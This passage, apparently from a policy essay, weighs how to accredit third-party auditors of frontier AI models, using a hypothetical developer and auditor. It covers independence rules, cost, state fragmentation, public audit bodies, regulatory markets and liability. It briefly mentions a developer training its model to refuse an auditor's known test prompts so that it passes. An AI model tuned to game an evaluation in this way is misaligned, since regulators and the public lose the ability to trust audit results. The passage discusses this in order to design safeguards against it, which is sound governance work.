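Researchers are still working out what a good method would look like. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues for a method that covers both how people build a system and what it does, from start to finish. The method should also give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations and have evidence that it works. The paper's prototype has had some early testing and is useful research, but an accreditation body could not reasonably reject Tolland for using a different method.

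The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a proposed federal framework. It argues that the framework's obligations form a sequence, in which third-party audits and other important requirements depend on earlier steps that the framework does not state. A government that accredits auditors before anyone has defined a good test may be taking the steps in the wrong order.

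AI auditing and cybersecurity differ less than they may seem to, though. A security certificate does not prove that nobody can break in, and penetration testers also search for faults without a complete list of where to look. An accreditation scheme for such open-ended work needs a way to tell skilled testers from unskilled ones, which is easier than agreeing on a test that proves safety. The scheme could test AI auditors in exercises with planted faults, as FedRAMP tests security assessors on a simulated network.

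Whether there is enough agreement therefore depends on what Northmere claims.

| Northmere's claim | What the auditor must do | Enough agreement to accredit auditors now? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every copy of the weights | Sample records, interview staff, look for other ways to copy | Yes, security auditors already do this |
| Staff follow the company's safety framework | Compare records and interviews with the framework | Mostly, if its wording is clear |
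| The model refuses 99% of a fixed set of requests | Run a repeatable test on a named version | Mostly, though graders may disagree about some answers |
| Nobody can get help with a virus from the model | Rule out every way of asking | No |
| The next model will be equally safe | Predict the behaviour of something that does not exist yet | No |

### What an accreditation body could check already

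Supporters of early accreditation can reply that an auditor's independence, records and honesty about scope do not depend on a settled test. Somebody can find out whether Tolland owns shares in Northmere without deciding how Tolland should test the model. They can also check whether Tolland ran the 2,000 requests it reported, even if experts disagree about whether 2,000 was enough.

Evaluators have agreed on some of these conditions. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. They also say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, make payment depend on the findings, or have other significant business with them. None of these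 conditions prescribes a test. The rule on other business would probably disqualify Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, because Accenture uses Anthropic's programming tool.

In *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, wildandempty proposes publishing a short summary of each audit and keeping a confidential annex with the prompts, logs and remaining risks, so that another assessor can repeat the tests. Germer thinks the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, needs such records too.

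Accreditation could also cover how auditors protect their tests. A developer that sees the test prompts could train its model to refuse exactly those. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, ran a pilot with Google DeepMind to address this. Three DeepMind employees wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An accreditation body could require an arrangement like this without deciding what the prompts should be.

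Even independence is disputed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' working conditions. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also considers it too lenient about family ties and friendships.

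Most of these gaps could be closed with a few more sentences, and California's AB 1405 already has a rule on recent employment. The gaps show that the Forum's members should not write the accreditation rules alone, since many of them would find a stricter rule inconvenient. One of Bak-Coleman's complaints is harder to fix, because no rule for evaluators can stop them from wanting access to the next model, and only requiring developers to provide that access would.

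The reply has another limit, because an independent auditor with perfect records may still rely on a useless test. But good records allow other people to discover that the test was useless, and comparing many audits is one of the better ways to learn which tests work. Groves and colleagues describe current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, which makes such comparisons difficult. Accrediting auditors for their conduct first could therefore help settle which methods to use.

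### Freezing a poor method

Critics fear that accreditation would keep auditors using the methods that existed when the rules were written. If a committee revised its standard every five years and Northmere released four models a year, each version of the standard would cover 20 models.

New York City's law on hiring tools gives them some support. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears too narrow in scope to have changed employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the same law, points to the discretion it gave employers and its reliance on job seekers to hold them to account. The city fixed the measure auditors had to use but left employers a lot of freedom. An accreditation scheme could instead set strict rules on conflicts of interest and records, and let auditors choose their tests if they justify the choice. Any test the scheme did prescribe could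 lapse after a year unless the scheme owner renewed it.

Waiting can also entrench poor methods. The six companies in the White House accord are hiring auditors this month, and what those auditors do will probably become normal practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses proposals for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers. It argues that open questions about the body's funding and access are problems for the designers to solve, not reasons to delay. This is persuasive for questions that a legislature can settle by choosing an answer, such as who pays, but whether a test detects dangerous behaviour has to be settled with evidence.

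### Who could afford accreditation

Auditors have to pay for accreditation before it brings them any work. Suppose fees, paperwork and staff time come to $150,000 a year. That is 10% of the income of a small research group that earns $1.5 million, but 0.05% for an accounting firm that earns $300 million from audits. The accounting firm also already has staff who write procedures. Requiring accreditation now could therefore keep out small groups, even though one of them may have the only person who would have thought of an attack that gets past an AI system's safeguards.

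Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology has warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Desai also worries about cost, but for small developers that have to buy audits. A scheme that followed her advice might keep audits affordable for those developers and still be too expensive for small audit firms.

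Scheme owners could charge small firms less, or accredit a group for one kind of test without making it set up everything a full certification body needs. The Federation of American Scientists wants public policy to create steady funding for new auditors. A small group could also work as a subcontractor, though an accounting firm that controlled the contract might drop the group's most awkward findings. These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it, because any requirements on skill and record-keeping will exclude some people who are good at finding faults.

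### A seal that earns less trust than it gets

Suppose 40 firms offer AI audits. Ten have serious conflicts of interest or invent some of their results, 12 are honest but use weak tests, and 18 do sound work. An accreditation body that checks only conduct rejects eight of the first ten and accredits the other 32 firms. Sound firms then make up 56% of accredited firms, compared with 45% of all firms.

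A customer who picks an accredited firm at random is therefore better off. But a customer who assumes an accredited firm's tests are good will be wrong 44% of the time, and may stop asking questions that would reveal a weak test. If accreditation made customers careless enough, they could end up worse off than before.

As with Tolland's certificate, a more exact name could help. "Accredited for independence and record-keeping; test methods not assessed" is clumsy, but it would be harder to misread than "accredited AI auditor". The risk of misreading will shrink as accreditation covers more test methods, which is a reason to add each method as soon as there is good evidence for it.

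### Different rules in different states

According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws on AI auditors, saying they would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, and could add to regulatory fragmentation. Its members would rather deal with one set of rules, or perhaps with fewer rules, but fragmentation would still be expensive. If three states each required a separate accreditation at $150,000 a year, the small research group would have to spend 30% of its income on them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, says dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so the problem could spread well beyond three states.

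Mutual recognition, the usual remedy when states differ, would be fairly easy for conduct rules, since a ban on owning the client's shares means much the same in Illinois as in California. Mutual recognition of test methods would have to wait until common methods exist. Until then, two states will learn more by trying different ways of accrediting auditors and checking the results afterwards than by adopting the same untested approach.

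OpenAI supported both California laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. A federal scheme would reduce duplication but could replace stricter state rules with weaker ones, so its effect on audits would depend on its terms.

### Audits by a public body

Governments could also do the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries to see when public bodies do the work. It divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses those auditors.

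Public bodies tended to do more where a few companies dominated the market and where an industry scored high on four criteria that Stein and colleagues together call criticality. Northmere's two claims score differently on these criteria.

| Criterion | Testing for help with viruses | Checking who copied the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | High, since nobody knows how much the answers would help | Lower, since file theft is familiar |
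| Possible harm to outsiders | Very high | High if the thief misuses the model |
| Cost of checking the claim | High, with scarce specialists and long attacks | Moderate |
| Sensitivity of the information | High, since the results could help an attacker | Moderate |

Stein and colleagues propose a similar division of work for advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review governance and security and run tests that need only a model's answers. This division fits the current state of audit methods rather well, because public testers would do much of the work that has the fewest standards to accredit against, and private firms would do the work most like existing security audits.

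The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits were any good. Its measures are also rough. For example, it measures uncertainty partly by the length of an industry's ISO standards and the share still under development. The pattern could reflect history or politics as much as sensible design, so it is weak evidence that public audits would work better for AI. The reasoning about secrecy and conflicts of interest is stronger, because a public body does not need Northmere's fees and can get security clearances for its staff.

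However, a public body needs staff and protection from politicians. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that agencies should therefore oversee private auditors instead of replacing them.

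The proposed clearinghouse would accredit audit firms, collect fees from developers and decide which firm audits which developer. This would reduce conflicts of interest more than accreditation alone, much as random assignment and pooled fees did in Gujarat. But the fee would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or a large customer required the audits.

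### Competing licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a larger role for private firms. They think that legislatures cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, but that leaving the standards to industry would let private companies make decisions that belong to the public. In a regulatory market, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best ways of achieving those results. Developers must buy the regulators' services. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.

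The government might decide, for instance, that no more than one beginner in 1,000 should get useful help with a virus from a model. Tolland and its rivals could then use any tests and safeguards they liked, and a firm that found a better method could adopt it immediately. A developer would still be tempted to choose the most lenient licensed firm, so the government would have to measure the results itself and withdraw licences from firms that failed. It might count incidents of leaked patient records, but measuring help with viruses would require the same reliable tests that accreditation lacks.

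The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, makes a hopeful case for a market in such verification. Its speakers said that assessors are already evaluating deployed systems, though with far too few resources. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said companies would probably achieve safety "if you can clearly identify what it means to be safe". Nobody can yet define safety that clearly for many of the worst risks.

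### Liability and insurance

Courts and insurers could create some of the same pressure without any official having to define a good auditor in advance. If Northmere has to pay for the harm its model does, it has a reason to hire an auditor who finds faults rather than a lenient one. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* says that information from AI accountability measures can also help injured people bring cases and help developers show that they followed a defensible process.

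This works best for harms that a company can afford. Suppose Northmere's model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so precautions that cost less than that would be worth taking. But if Northmere is worth $2 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200,000 a year. An insurer that covers it for up to $100 million would expect to lose $10,000 a year, which is too little to pay for a proper audit.

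Insurers could judge auditors better where losses are frequent and moderate. If several hospitals a year claimed for leaked records, an insurer would soon learn which auditors' certificates predicted fewer claims and could charge less to developers who held them. The insurer would have a direct financial interest in accurate audits, which accreditation bodies often lack.

Legislatures can also reward developers that pass an audit by giving them some protection from liability in court. This safe harbour makes a certificate more valuable whether or not the audit was careful, so it increases demand for lenient auditors as well as good ones. A legislature that offers one therefore has a greater need for accreditation and back-checks. California avoided much of this danger by weakening the protection in SB 813 before the bill became law.

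### What happens after a bad result

The Center for Democracy and Technology does not dismiss outside assessment, but it does not support rushing to accredit auditors either. In work from September 2026, it warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Broadband Breakfast reports that the center also says industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may overlook civil rights. An accreditation body could make the same mistake if it recognised expertise in viruses and cyberattacks but had no category for people who can tell whether a model treats patients unfairly.

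Miranda Bogen, who founded the Center's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Accreditation would give Northmere's auditor more credibility, but it would not oblige Northmere to fix anything. If Tolland found that the model would help create a virus, someone would still need the power and a reason to delay the release.
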